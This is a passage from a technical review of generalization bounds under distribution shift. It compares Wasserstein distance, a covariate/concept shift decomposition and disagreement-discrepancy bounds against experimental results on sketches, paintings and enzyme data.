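| 150 | 47.0 | 6.76 | 55.0 | 2.21 |
| 200 | 45.4 | 5.71 | 53.5 | 4.40 |
| 250 | 44.7 | 5.11 | 66.6 | 4.48 |

The paper argues that choosing by MMD made the model unstable and hurt its performance on photographs, while choosing by transport distance did not. But the change in error was smaller with MMD in every round. Over all ten rows, the rank correlation between output distance and change in error is 0.04.

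The other experiment was more successful. It used 20 versions of a photograph model, each fine-tuned on sketches. The aim was to identify the versions a company should refuse to deploy because they had become worse on photographs. Each version's score was the output distance plus the shift term. The rank correlation between the score and the true change was 0.944. With a harm threshold of 0.13, the AUROC was 1.0, meaning that every harmful version scored higher than every harmless one.

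This is weak evidence about W1, however, because the estimated distance was almost the same for all 20 versions, so the output distance accounted for nearly all of the result. The baseline, which used only the model's average confidence, had an AUROC of 0.98. At this threshold 11 versions were harmful and 9 were not, and the baseline correctly ranked 97 of the 99 pairs of one harmful and one harmless version. At a threshold of 0.23 the two methods tied.

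A score can rank models well without being a valid bound, because a bound must always be at least as large as the true harm. For example, dividing a valid bound by 1,000 leaves its AUROC unchanged but could make it smaller than the harm. The full range of the loss is always a valid bound, but it cannot rank models because it is the same for all of them.

### Separating covariate shift from concept shift

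The 2025 paper by Chen and Xia splits the damage differently. For any model h, its bound has the form

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + L_x S_cov + L_y S_cpt

where L_x and L_y are the rates at which the loss changes with the input and with the label. S_cov is the smoothed transport cost between the two input distributions. S_cpt uses the plan that attains this cost. For each pair of inputs in the plan, it takes the W1 distance between their label distributions, and then averages over pairs. The proof pairs the inputs first and the labels second, and applies the Lipschitz condition to each.

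The usual definition of concept shift compares the labelling rules of P and Q at the same input. If the target inputs lie where P has no inputs, P has no labelling rule there. The pairing avoids this problem. In the earlier example, with training inputs at odd multiples of 0.001 and target inputs at even ones, the usual definition has no fixed value, but S_cpt is 0 if the labels agree and 1 if they all differ.

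The split can make the bound looser than one based on the joint W1 distance between labelled examples. In the earlier example of two inputs 0.01 apart with reversed labels, the joint distance gave a bound of 0.02 on the change in logistic risk. The input distributions are identical, so with very little smoothing the plan pairs each input with itself. This makes S_cpt 1 and the split bound 2.

All the quantities can be estimated, but S_cpt requires labelled target examples. Testing the model on those examples would measure its target risk directly, so the bound is mainly useful for showing which kind of shift is responsible. The estimate of S_cpt is too high when labels are noisy, because it compares single labels instead of label distributions. If every label is a coin flip under both distributions, S_cpt is 0 but the estimate is about 0.5. In a test by Chen and Xia with a true S_cpt of 1,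 noise with standard deviation 0.5 raised the estimate by 0.14, and noise with standard deviation 1 raised it by 0.49.

The 2025 paper tested the bound on data from a public competition to predict the temperatures at which mutated enzymes lose their structure. It trained a small network on the largest enzyme family and tested it on the other 179. The estimated bound followed the test error closely, but the paper did not compare it with earlier bounds. The 2026 paper trained on 60 families and tested on 120, with a similar result, and attributed the models' failure to a large concept shift between families. It also used two image benchmarks, and the bound tracked test error well on the first, which has handwritten digits whose colours change between training and test. On the second, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the bound was looser but followed the same trend as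 the error within each run.

The 2026 paper compares its bound with that of Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues on synthetic data with 10 features and a logistic labelling rule. Computing the older bound requires knowing the labelling rules everywhere, which is possible only with synthetic data. The new bound became tighter than the older one as either kind of shift grew. Chen and Xia attribute this to inputs that occur under only one distribution, which can't be the reason here because both input distributions are normal and cover the whole space. The more likely cause is the older bound's measure of input shift, which takes the worst case over pairs of models.

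### Searching for a critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use unlabelled target inputs to search for the worst case among the models available to the learner. They take a trained classifier h and look for another allowed classifier, the critic, that disagrees with h as often as possible on target inputs and as rarely as possible on training inputs. The difference between the two disagreement rates is the disagreement discrepancy, and adding it to the error of h on P gives the bound. The disagreement discrepancy resembles the discrepancy distance, but one of the two models is fixed as the learned one, which removes many irrelevant pairs.

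The bound holds, up to sampling error, if the disagreement discrepancy of the true labels is no larger than that of the best critic, and if the search finds a good critic. The proof has to assume the second condition because the search maximises a substitute for the discrepancy. Either assumption can fail. In the example with odd and even multiples of 0.001, the learned classifier h predicts 0 everywhere. Any other threshold disagrees with h about equally often on the training and target inputs, so the critic's discrepancy is about 0.002. If the target labels are all 1, the true error is 100%. A richer class of critics makes the first assumption more plausible but can make the bound useless. If some critic agrees with h on every training input and disagrees on every target input, the bound is at least 100%.

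Rosenfeld and Garg are motivated by the difference between a bound and a score. They report that earlier methods either gave vacuous bounds in practice or were accurate on average but badly underestimated the error on a sizeable fraction of shifts. The output distance that ranked the fine-tuned sketch models so well also measures disagreement between two models. It can be computed without target labels or a critic, but it gives no guarantee.

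### Does W1 predict the loss of accuracy?

The experiments give only weak evidence on this question. The sketch experiment is uninformative because the distance hardly varied. In the painting experiment, the transport policy reduced the distance in every round, from 0.018 to 0.003, while the change in error on photographs first rose from 5.82 to 8.71 points and then fell to 5.11. Under the MMD policy, smaller distances went with larger changes in error, with a rank correlation of −0.7 over the five rounds. Sample distances are unreliable for batches of this size, which had between 50 and 250 images with 2,048 features each, and the number of labelled paintings changed along with the distance.

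Nayak and colleagues varied the distance more systematically in their fine-tuning experiments and found that only distances computed from gradients reliably predicted the target loss.

As shown earlier, a distance on inputs alone can understate the harm from a shift. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shifts, and that different shifts call for different remedies. A measure that looks good on these benchmarks may fail on a problem like the enzyme competition, where the relation between inputs and labels changes from one family to the next.
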